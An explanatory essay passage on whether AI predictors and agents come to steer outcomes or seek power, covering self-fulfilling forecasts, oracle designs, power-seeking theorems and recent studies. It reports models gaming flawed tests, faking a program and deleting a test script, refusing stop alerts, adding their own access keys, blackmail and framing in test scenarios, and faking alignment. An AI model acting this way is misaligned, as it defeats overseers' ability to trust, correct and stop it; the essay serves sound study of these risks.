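Sometimes no self-consistent forecast exists. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. Any forecast up to 70% is too low because these patients don't get the extra care, and any forecast above 70% is too high because they do. A predictor gets its best expected score by forecasting exactly 70%, which denies these patients the care that would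 save most of them.

Hudson adds that in the worst case the incentive could threaten humanity's survival, because dead humans are more predictable than live ones. A forecaster would need enormous influence to act on that incentive. It would also need a reward that covered long-term results, because a system scored on one question at a time gains only by influencing the answer to that question.

### When accuracy rewards influence

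All these incentives arise only if some process compares forecasts by how well they score after people have seen them. Fitting a model to a fixed record involves no such comparison. A model that learns from bank failures between 1990 and 2020 cannot change any of them, so its training never rewards it for causing a bank run. Bengio's consequence-invariant training relies on the same fact.

Developers often retrain a model on newer data, which include the effects of its earlier forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues showed that repeated retraining settles on a self-consistent model if the forecasts' influence is weak enough and the measure of error is suitable. Each round treats the latest data as given, so retraining doesn't favor one self-consistent forecast over another.

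A system that only predicts can still lead to a bad result. Oesterheld and colleagues give a formula for a bank with self-consistent forecasts at 10%, 60% and 90%. If each new forecast equals the real probability that the last one produced, a first forecast of 50% falls to 10%, and a first forecast of 70% rises to 90%. The first forecast therefore determines which probability the bank ends up with, even though the system wasn't trained to produce either result.

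Hudson describes several ways a real incentive could arise. A model might search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might keep the models whose published forecasts did best. A model that learned to pursue accuracy on historical data might continue to pursue it once its answers affect the world.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether the training method affects whether a model learns to make its future predictions easier. In one test, a model repeatedly guessed two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But guessing above 0.5 for the second number made the first easier to guess in the next round. Ordinary training, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its current error, did not produce models that exploited this. The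 researchers then trained many models at once and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, models often learned to guess above 0.5, which increased their current error but made the next round easier, although the measure of success had not changed.

In their simulated news service, the same selection made recommendations more accurate but also changed readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among models that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a model has to be fairly capable to exploit the incentive.

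This behaviour didn't always require competition between models. In another test, cooperating reduced a model's reward in the current round but increased it in the next. One common reinforcement learning method, set to count only the immediate reward, still mostly cooperated in three of five runs. The method was responding to a correlation between the model's previous choice and its current one. A developer therefore cannot rule out this behaviour just by setting a system to count only immediate reward.

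### What today's training rewards

A language model's initial training uses existing text, so it mostly lacks an incentive to steer events. Bengio and colleagues noted that the later training on what raters like, called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, does reward influence on people. Krueger and colleagues add that a model could score better by making people's preferences easier to satisfy.

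This feedback reflects someone's opinion of the answer, which may have little to do with whether a forecast comes true. A chatbot that tells a worried depositor the bank is safe may win approval immediately, even if the bank fails a month later. Training on user approval therefore rewards a model for influencing its users, but usually not for making its forecasts come true.

Forecasting models may be closer to the bank example. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) cites work on reinforcement learning from real outcomes. Testing a model on past events, or keeping its forecasts private until the outcome is known, creates no incentive to influence events. But if the developer publishes the forecasts and then rewards the model for the ones that come true, the model has an incentive to make them come true.

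Some language models also help produce the data for their own later training. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that serves one group of users badly. Those users ask it fewer questions, so the developer collects less data from them for the next version.

In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied a router, a program that chooses how a language model system handles each request. The router's choices determined which responses it later learned from. Standard statistical methods understated the uncertainty about where the system would settle, because errors in one round changed the data for the next.

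Both papers concern feedback that can change a system without anyone intending it. Neither tests whether a language model will choose a forecast *because* publishing it would make it come true. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues come closer to testing this, but they used very small models in artificial settings.

### Whether good predictors become goal-directed

Some writers on AI safety think a powerful predictor could be dangerous even if it learned only from fixed data. In one version of the argument, a very good model of the world would include the predictor itself and people's reactions to its answers. To be accurate, the predictor would have to give an answer that stayed true after people read it. It would then behave as if its goal were to make the world match its predictions.

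This does not follow. In the bank example, a forecast of either 20% or 99% would still be accurate after it was published. To prefer 99%, a system would have to compare how well the two forecasts would score, and a program that only extends patterns from past data does not have to make that comparison.

In a better version of the argument, predicting difficult things such as wars or scientific discoveries requires a system to decide which evidence to examine and which calculations are worth running. Training shapes those decisions to serve accuracy, so it might produce a system that pursues accuracy by any available means. During training on old data, the only means is better reasoning. After release, the system could also make the world more predictable, or break into other computers for more processing power. Training would not have removed this tendency, because the system would have given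 the same answers as a harmless predictor on every past example.

Critics reply that training improves a partly working system in small steps, rather than starting with a finished schemer. A system with a crude tendency to steer events would sometimes act on it during training and give a worse answer, and the next adjustment would remove some of the tendency. They also point out that a system could match all the training data and then crash on its first day of use. Training does not rule this out, but nobody expects it for that reason alone, so defenders need a specific reason to expect a schemer.

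Defenders answer that the tendency might stay inactive until the system understood its situation well enough to avoid such mistakes. Their reason for expecting such a tendency resembles Soares's argument about long tasks, and it is more persuasive for a system that plans its own research for days than for one that produces a number in a single step. It suggests that training could produce a goal-directed predictor, but doesn't show that this is likely. Good forecasts of past events can't show whether a system is goal-directed, since one that only predicts would make them too.

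### Remedies and their costs

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, an automated system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and scores the oracle. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads its answer. Influencing readers can't raise its score, so its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer. Asked about the bank, it would give the chance of failure if nobody published a forecast.

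That answer may be wrong if people do read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. The gap could become much larger if governments and businesses relied on an oracle every day, because a day without its answers would then be very unusual.

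The oracle also learns only from hidden answers that an automatic system can check. For it to learn whether a drug works, somebody must test the drug even when the oracle's answer is hidden. Staff must also not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

An oracle's answer can be more useful as a warning if it describes a world without the oracle. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people want predictions of risks to be self-defeating. If an oracle predicts that a bank would probably fail without a warning, regulators can act on that prediction to save the bank.

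Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggested limiting an oracle to a short list of answers that people consider safe. This would prevent it from writing a manipulative essay, but a "yes" when asked whether a bank will fail could still start a run on it.

Another approach, similar to the training Drexler suggested for advisers, is to ask what would happen under each possible response to the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a correct answer always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through that response. For example, a forecast of many Covid-19 infections may lead to restrictions that prevent them, but a forecast of many infections without restrictions and few with them can remain true.

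However, people choose only one response, so they can check only part of such a forecast. In Hudson's hospital, a forecaster could correctly say that 90% of the patients will die without extra care and falsely say that even more will die with it. The hospital would withhold the care and never discover the lie. The forecaster's expected error would be 0.09, compared with 0.16 if it told the truth and the patients received the care.

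Hudson's remedy is to have at least two predictors compete. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals, so none gains an advantage by making the outcome easier for all of them to predict. For each option, the hospital believes the most favourable forecast. Suppose one predictor says 95% of patients will die with extra care, while an honest predictor says 20%. The hospital gives the care, and the honest predictor scores higher because its expected error is about 0.16, compared with 0.72 for its rival.

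Hudson proved that no predictor can gain by lying if the others are honest, and that the decision maker takes the best option in every stable outcome. In simple experiments, this kind of training improved accuracy and could remove manipulative behaviour a model had already learned. But the main proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. A predictor with much better information than its rivals about one treatment might still gain by steering the hospital towards it, and predictors that shared a mistaken belief would not correct each other.

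Bengio and colleagues would have ordinary software choose between self-consistent forecasts, using written rules that people can inspect. If no forecast were self-consistent, the software could choose the one that came closest. In the bank example, a rule that favours less harm would select the 20% forecast. The software would first have to find that forecast, using the Predictor's estimates of how people would react.

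Whoever writes the rule would also be choosing which future the forecast helps bring about. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) reports that developers can always find well-calibrated predictions efficiently, even when the predictions shape events, but that these predictions are not always desirable. A bank's depositors and its competitors might prefer different forecasts, both of which could be accurate.

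## Whether power-seeking arises without being trained

A developer can easily avoid rewarding a system for gaining money, access or influence. Carlsmith doubts that this would help much, because he expects that a system that makes plans will seek power as a means to ordinary goals. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to work out how general that tendency is. Since 2025, researchers have also trained language models on narrow tasks unrelated to power and looked for wider changes in their behaviour.

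### A robot with a choice of rooms

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the first formal theory of this tendency. For example, a robot might be able to enter either room A or a hallway that leads to rooms B and C. It stays forever in the first room it enters and keeps receiving that room's reward. If the three rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, each room is equally likely to have the highest one, so a robot that always makes the best choice will enter the hallway two times in three, even though the hallway itself has no reward. If entering room A means switching off, the robot will usually avoid switching off, and with 99 rooms beyond the hallway it would do so 99 times in 100.

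The general result does not require rewards to be drawn at random. Any three different rewards, such as 1, 5 and 9, can be assigned to the rooms in six ways, and four of these put the largest beyond the hallway. Turner and colleagues proved that this kind of counting works in many environments. If the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of all those available after another, then at least as many rearrangements of any set of rewards favour the first action, which keeps more options open, as favour the second.

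They also gave a definition of power. The power of a situation *s* is

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\*(*s*) is the most reward a system could collect from *s* onwards, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which the formula subtracts because power concerns the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite. The formula averages over all the rewards the system might have, so power in this sense is the ability to do well whatever one's goal is. If every reward between 0 and 1 is equally likely, room A has a power of 1/2, and the hallway has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the higher of two such rewards.

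"At least as many" is only a lower bound, and the real proportion can be much higher. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, returns to an environment in which an agent can shut down or settle in one of three other states. For at least three quarters of the rearrangements, an agent that maximises its average reward does best by avoiding shutdown. The paper suggests that dying immediately might be best for Pac-Man under only one in a million reward functions.

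The theorems concern *optimal policies*, which are complete plans of action that collect as much reward as possible. In Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an optimal policy "tends to" take an action if the action is optimal for most reward functions. Applying this result to the policies that training produces requires a separate step. Counting possible rewards does not show which goals training will produce, because developers don't choose rewards at random. It also doesn't show that a trained system maximises reward. Developers use reward to adjust a network, and as Thorstad points out, the network may compute something quite different from what they rewarded. Neither the theorems nor Russell's argument about the coffee robot applies to a system that does not compare possible futures.

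### From keeping options open to taking over

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on AI risk often treat as one. The first is that power would help with many goals, and the second is that many intelligent agents would pursue it. The third and strongest is that many agents would pursue so much power that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. An argument for existential catastrophe depends on the third claim. Thorstad says that money would help him with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which usually seek some power without trying to destroy every competitor.

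Thorstad argues that the theorems do not establish even the middle claim about power in the ordinary sense. They show that optimal agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense. An agent with great power by their definition may simply be well placed to achieve its goal, such as saving the whales.

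Whether one agent's power takes away from another's depends on what they want. The philosopher Christian Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would go along with anyone's suggestion. Each friend has absolute power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. But when agents want different things and won't defer, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others cannot stop it. A machine that keeps its options open could therefore threaten people whose plans conflict with its own. This partly answers Thorstad, but it assumes that the machine's goals would conflict with people's, which his opponents still have to show.

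In one of his objections, designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, which a system can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most rewards favour going there over anything else. Designers could then make AI safe just by adding more harmless states. The obvious reply is that a sensible system would regard these states as much the same. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what a system will do, and the argument that it will avoid shutdown also loses much of its support.

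In the robot example, if rooms B and C always had equal rewards, the best reward would lie beyond the hallway only half the time. Defenders can say that the futures open to a working machine differ from one another in more important ways than the various ways of being switched off do. That is plausible for many goals, but it is a judgement about the world and about which goals systems are likely to have, and it does not follow from the theorem.

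Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about anyone's behaviour by rearranging their values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he nearly became one. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most rearrangements would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. Likewise, a system that learns its values from reasonably good examples might be unlikely to end up with a random rearrangement of them.

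This is reassuring only to the extent that training reliably gives a system the values its developers want. Thorstad thinks language models are promising because they understand moral reasons. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It said it would not and explained why. This is good evidence that the model understood the question, but weaker evidence about how a system would act on a long task with tools and nobody watching.

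### Agents with unknown goals

Gallow and Tarsney have each asked what we can predict about a rational agent without knowing its goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. If Sia has five options, Gallow counts one as favoured if the chance that she takes it is above one in five. This is a low standard, because she could still be unlikely to take a favoured option.

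Even so, Gallow finds only three biases. Sia tends to leave less to chance, to protect her current desires, and to choose actions that give her more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or improving her own mind. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, for example, building a better brain first would just delay her. Some reply that a superintelligence could gather resources with very little downside. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the downsides would be small is already assuming something about Sia's desires.

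One objection is that Gallow compares two particular plans, which cannot show how often a given step appears in the best plans. Any two detailed plans might be equally likely to suit a random set of desires, even if nearly all the best plans begin with better technology. Another objection is that Gallow treats Sia's feelings about each possible world as independent, whereas a real agent would probably value similar worlds similarly. Answering readers of a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow described two opposing biases. An action that opens up more choices is the start of more plans, which makes it more likely that one of them is best, but it also leaves more to chance. Gallow could not say which bias would be stronger in a realistic case.

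Philosophers also dispute whether a rational agent would tend to protect its goals, which matters because a system that did so would resist correction. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that being rational about how to achieve its goals does not require an agent to preserve them.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to the original idea. He defines power in several ways, all based on the range of outcomes an agent could bring about and how likely it could make them. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If a position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, as a large gift of money roughly does, almost any agent will prefer it and accept at least a small risk to get it.

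Most real choices are harder to rank, because each option gives an agent some abilities and takes away others. Suppose ten outcomes are possible. The first option lets an agent rule out one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's chance to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome will take the first option. An agent that wants only one outcome will take the second, because its chance of success is 25% instead of 11%. Whichever option we say gives more power, that ranking won't predict the agent's choice unless we know what it wants. Tarsney proved that no definition of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what an agent with random goals will tend to choose.

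The prediction improves as more power comes within reach. The ability to bring about almost any outcome would serve almost any goal, so an agent would usually want it. In a world of many rivals, where nobody can come close to absolute power and trying for it is dangerous, people can predict much less about what a system will do from knowing that power is useful. This agrees with Carlsmith's view of an AI's incentives.

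Tarsney says training may give real systems values that make them uninterested in power, and he does not claim that their goals will be random. But if nobody knew whether training had given them such values, he thinks even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should be very worrying. This is a sensible reply to anyone who rejects the argument because it isn't certain. The size of the risk still depends on what training does, which researchers have to find out through experiments.

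### Imitation and reward

In his September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio looks for the causes of several recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments or launched attacks. He traces unintended goals to the two main stages of training.

The first is imitation. A model can pick up the motives of the people whose writing it learns from, as he and Drexler had both pointed out before. The second is reinforcement learning. Developers reward the model for correct answers, which teaches it to reason, for completed tasks, which teaches it to act as an agent, and for answers that human raters like. After training, the system behaves as if it were still trying to earn rewards, although developers used them only to adjust the network.

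Bengio thinks this explains flattery, because raters often prefer agreeable answers to true ones. He thinks both stages of training contribute to self-preservation, because people often write about staying alive and controlling their circumstances, and reinforcement learning may give a system goals to which instrumental convergence applies. Groups of agents may also cooperate in unwanted ways if their goals overlap. He expects the problem to get worse as systems improve, because larger models trained for longer will be better at searching for actions that serve their goals.

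He presents these explanations as hypotheses, which are useful partly because they make different predictions. If models write about resisting shutdown because they imitate people, they should do so before any reinforcement learning, and how often they do it should depend on the text they were trained on. If the behaviour comes from pursuing rewards, it should become more common during reinforcement learning. Imitation could also lead to power-seeking in a way that doesn't depend on Turner's theorems, since a model could copy an ambitious character without working out that power would be useful. The model could still do harm if software carried out what it wrote.

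### Narrow training that produced broad misconduct

The best-known evidence comes from plain question-answering. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had given the finished GPT-4o model extra training, called *fine-tuning*, on nothing but insecure computer code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment* and have since produced it by training models on incorrect advice and even on harmless-looking data, such as unusual aesthetic preferences.

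The effect can be large. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models, each narrowly fine-tuned on medicine, finance or sports. Each model answered 168 questions on other subjects, eight times per question. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

Domingues and colleagues criticise such figures on several grounds. Another language model usually marks the answers, and a different marker or pass mark can change the rate a great deal even when the answers are identical. Some studies ask fewer than ten questions. Careless fine-tuning can also lead a model to give bad advice by making it less competent.

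They built a larger test to deal with these problems, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misconduct. For twelve of their thirteen sets of bad training data, they also trained a comparison model on the same questions with good answers. The comparison models showed almost no increase in misconduct, so the increase in the other models came from the bad answers rather than the extra training itself. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misconduct could misbehave in very different ways. For example, one might become deceptive and another abusive.

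This is strong evidence that training for one kind of bad behaviour can produce others that nobody intended. It is much weaker evidence about power-seeking, which is not one of the eight kinds of misconduct. Domingues and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models trained on insecure code tended to express more interest in control, while models trained on incorrect advice tended to give harmful recommendations. But a model that writes in favour of ruling the world when asked for its opinion has not tried to rule it, and may not be pursuing any goal.

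Researchers also disagree about why the effect occurs. One explanation is that the original training taught the model to portray many kinds of character, and the bad examples strengthen a villainous one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity as it read a question, before any narrow fine-tuning. The recordings helped to predict how misaligned its answers to that question would be after that fine-tuning, even with a model that had previously only learned to predict text. Some of what determines the misconduct is therefore already present after the imitation stage, as Bengio's account would suggest, though the result does not show that the model would misbehave without the later training.

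### Learning to cheat on tests

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning. They trained models on programming tasks with flawed tests, so that a model could earn the reward by cheating, which is called *reward hacking*. The models that learned to cheat also began to reason about harmful goals, sabotage safety research, and fake agreement with their training.

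Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests they had altered to accept only wrong answers. The instructions included hints about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

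Jose and Stastny then tested whether the models would misbehave as agents. In one scenario, a model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and learned that the firm would expand its AI programme if one more human manager broke the rules. It could increase its own influence by framing someone for an invented violation. These actions are much closer to power-seeking than a rude answer is. When these results were combined with scores from long simulated conversations, misconduct rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to.

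A single change to the instructions, called *inoculation prompting*, prevented most of this. When Jose and Stastny told the model during training that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", it still learned to cheat, but it later behaved about as well as models that had never cheated. The result suggests that the model had linked cheating with being a bad sort of AI, and that permission to cheat weakened the link. If the habit of exploiting flaws were enough to cause wider misconduct, changing the description should have made little difference.

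The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Another team found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models it tested. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, puts more emphasis on a general tendency to pursue whatever an imperfect test rewards. That tendency would help explain how cheating spreads from one task to another, but it less easily explains why a model would blackmail someone when no test rewards blackmail.

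These experiments don't show power-seeking arising from innocent training, because the developers rewarded dishonesty, told the model how to cheat, and then tested it in stories that made misconduct tempting. But companies often train models on tests with flaws they haven't noticed, so they could realistically reward some dishonesty by accident. The experiments show that leaving power out of the training is not enough to prevent power-seeking if the training rewards other kinds of misconduct.

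### What models learn from text about AI

Jose and Stastny also tested whether they could protect a model beforehand by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating on tests as a useful way for developers to find flaws. One was a fictional history of how AI safety researchers had "learned to love the hack". Afterwards the model spoke well of cheating, kept this view when someone argued against it, and approved of examples of its own cheating.

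The documents made the model behave somewhat worse in the blackmail scenario even before the reinforcement learning. Once it had learned to cheat, its overall misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not been trained on the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that training on so much text about cheating strengthened the model's association between cheating and misalignment, even though the documents described cheating favourably.

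A further experiment used documents that linked cheating with particular ethical views, which the model had no reason to connect already. After learning to cheat, the model did adopt those views. Text about AI can therefore influence what a model learns from later rewards, but developers may find it easier to create a new association than to replace an old one. The model's stated opinions in the study were also a poor guide to how it would behave after more training, which is a reason for caution about Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o.

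None of this shows how much ordinary stories about dangerous AI affect today's models. The documents were far more repetitive than normal training text, and Jose and Stastny trained on them after the model's original training. A direct test would be to train two large models from scratch, one with the usual stories and one without, and compare how they behave before any reinforcement learning.

### Before and during reinforcement learning

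Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, come closer to separating the two stages in Bengio's account. They studied OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers had released many versions from different points in its training, and gave each version the same 76 prompts on topics such as avoiding shutdown, self-copying, hacking and deception. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer contained the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts.

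| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning, out of 76 |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 19 (25.0%) |
| After learning which answers people prefer | 29 (38.2%) |
| Early in reinforcement learning, at the peak | 35 (46.1%) |
| After reinforcement learning | 9 (11.8%) |

A quarter of the answers already contained reasoning about gaining power before reinforcement learning began, which fits the idea that models pick it up by imitation. This reasoning became less common as reinforcement learning continued, and a preliminary test of a larger version found a similar fall, from 35.5% to 22.4%. These results are evidence against the view that all reinforcement learning makes a model talk more about gaining power.

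They do not refute Bengio, however. The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a computer could check, mostly in mathematics and programming. It did not teach the model to complete long projects in the outside world, where Bengio would expect instrumental goals to be most useful. Alparslan and colleagues also started with a model that had already learned from example answers, so the study does not show what a model would do after learning only to predict text.

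The measurements are rough too. A second language model agreed with GPT-4o on only 69% of the answers on average, and on about 55% at the peak, where agreement by chance would be about half. The peak is also the highest of many uncertain readings, so part of the rise may be due to chance. More than half of the prompts used openly harmful language, and a model could score badly by playing along with them. The results also cover only what a model writes, and a model that reasons in writing about escaping shutdown may not try to escape when it has a computer to run.

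### Agents with a computer to run

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, gave seven models full use of a Linux machine and ten maintenance tasks, with up to 25 steps for each. Counting repeats, the models completed 2,800 tasks. The tasks did not require the model to gain power, but sometimes made it convenient. For example, a model that had to secure a remote login could quietly add its own key so that it could get back in later.

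A language model acting as judge flagged 51 of these for power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed about 40, or 1.4% of the total. After correcting for such errors, Azarm and colleagues estimated rates from zero for Grok-4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge probably didn't miss enough power-seeking to explain the low rates, since it flagged every run in which the researchers had ordered a model to gain privileges and ignore signals to stop.

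Some runs included a warning that the models would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of the tests. The flagged rate was 1.0% with the warning alone and 2.0% without it, whereas a strong drive to survive would be expected to increase power-seeking. When its score fell below the limit, Claude Opus 4.6 often went back to repair earlier failures, and openly said it was doing so to avoid termination. This is a kind of self-preservation, but the model pursued it by doing its assigned work better.

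The models were much less cooperative about stopping. During some runs, they received a security alert that told them to abandon their task and included the correct verification code. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Opus treated the code as stolen by an attacker, because the alert came through the same channel as a user's messages. GPT-5.2 responded with a request for a signed message, although the system had no way to sign one.

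A model's reason for refusing matters for predicting what a more capable system would do, even though an operator in an emergency would have the same problem either way. A model that refuses because it is worried about impostors should obey an order that arrives through a channel it trusts, while a model protecting its goals would look for another excuse. Azarm and colleagues could not send Claude, the model that refused most often, a system message in the middle of a conversation, so their test does not distinguish between these explanations for its refusals. They counted the refusals separately from power-seeking.

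Some of the behaviour that did count as power-seeking looks more like confusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of later tasks. After finishing one task, it sometimes guessed from the next one's name what was required and started on it without waiting for instructions. The judge treated this as the model extending its own role, but the model seems to have misunderstood what its job was.

Confusion may also explain part of the rise in power-seeking on harder tasks. The rate of power-seeking was 8.7% when a model needed 16 to 20 steps, against 1.0% when it needed five or fewer. A planner might have more reason to seek extra access when a task is difficult, but a model may also lose track of its task as a conversation gets longer. Two models, one of them Gemini 2.5 Pro, accounted for most of the pattern. A confused system can still delete important files or open a firewall to everyone, but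 it is unlikely to resist efforts to repair the damage, just as the nuclear contamination in Carlsmith's comparison does not resist being cleaned up.

Models also acted coherently toward goals other than power. GPT-5 mini could not build a database program that one task required, so it read the tests and wrote a fake program that gave the expected answers. GPT-5.2 deleted a test script after struggling for 15 steps. Grok-4 Fast never cheated, mainly because it gave up early, and it finished at most 43% of its tasks. Persistence made the other models more useful but also gave them more opportunities to cheat, which is close to what Soares predicted about systems that are good at long tasks. In these cases, however, the models were trying to get a passing grade.

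The study covers only short maintenance jobs, always in the same order. All seven models tested are older than today's leading systems, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also the judge. The reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks that the judge had labelled harmless. Even a true rate of 1.4% would mean 14,000 cases in a million tasks. Most of the cases that Azarm and colleagues describe were small excesses, such as an unnecessary change to a machine's settings, and none came near an attempt to take control from people.

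## Whether tools stay tools

The models in *SysAdmin* could misuse a computer because Azarm and colleagues had given them one. Without it, they would only have written text for someone to read, much as Karnofsky recommended in 2012. There are several reasons to expect that people will usually connect models to computers. Agents are worth more money, they may think better, and it takes little work to build one around an existing model. A system that people consult continually may already be an agent.

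### The cost of waiting for approval

Gwern's economic argument starts with the time people take to approve a tool's recommendations. If the person overseeing a trading program causes half the delay in each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of trading.

The incentive to remove the person grows as the software improves. Suppose an insurer's program takes 60 minutes to assess a claim, and an employee takes five minutes to approve the result. Dropping the approval would save less than 8% of the time. If a new program takes only one minute, dropping the approval would cut the total time from six minutes to one.

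People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where players can consult a chess program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Gwern recounts that by about 2007, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People who approve a program's choices all day can lose the skill to spot a bad one, so a company that keeps human reviewers may get little protection from them.

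Customers, too, usually want a result rather than advice. A driver who asks for directions, for example, wants to arrive. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise argues that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them.

A careful company will still keep a reviewer if mistakes are expensive enough. Suppose each approval costs $5, and one action in 1,000 would do $20,000 of damage. A reviewer who catches half of the bad actions saves an average of $10 per action, so the review is worth paying for. If better software reduces harmful actions to one in 10,000, the saving falls to $1 and the company has a reason to stop reviewing. Its calculation also leaves out damage to other people, unless the law or its customers make it pay for that damage.

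High-speed trading shows what can happen when software acts without human approval. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour. Gwern did not find this very surprising, because he thought no firm in that business could stay profitable with many people checking trades. But such firms can restrict which trades a program may make, so a system that acts without approval can still have narrow limits.

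### Choosing what to learn

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a learner that chooses its own evidence needs much less of it. Suppose researchers want to find the lowest temperature, between 1 and 1,024 degrees, at which a material fails. A system that chooses each test can halve the range every time by testing its midpoint, so it needs ten tests. A system that learns from tests at random temperatures might need a thousand or more to be as precise.

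Choosing what to compute helps in a similar way. A neural network does better if it can look again at the important parts of a sentence or spend longer on the hard parts of a problem. A fixed set of data is almost useless for learning some skills. A robot arm that moves at random will hardly ever grip anything, so a system trained only on records of random movements would have almost no successes to learn from. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, but it became superhuman by playing against itself.

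Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also compares the best possible systems, whereas a developer with a limited budget might get more from a tool.

Most of the choices in these examples affect nothing outside the computer. Rereading part of a sentence isn't aimed at changing the world, and AlphaGo plans only moves on the board. The examples show that goal-directed search is useful for thinking, but not that a system needs goals in the world to think well. The argument is stronger when the system doesn't already have the best evidence and would have to search the web, run code or order an experiment to get it.

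Another reply is that language models got most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text. On this view, most of the intellectual ability is in the large predictor, and agents are specialised products built on top of it. Recent training gives both sides some support. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven gains in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm. Reinforcement learning has therefore made models better at some kinds of thinking, but those models had already learned a great deal from prediction.

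### A loop around the model

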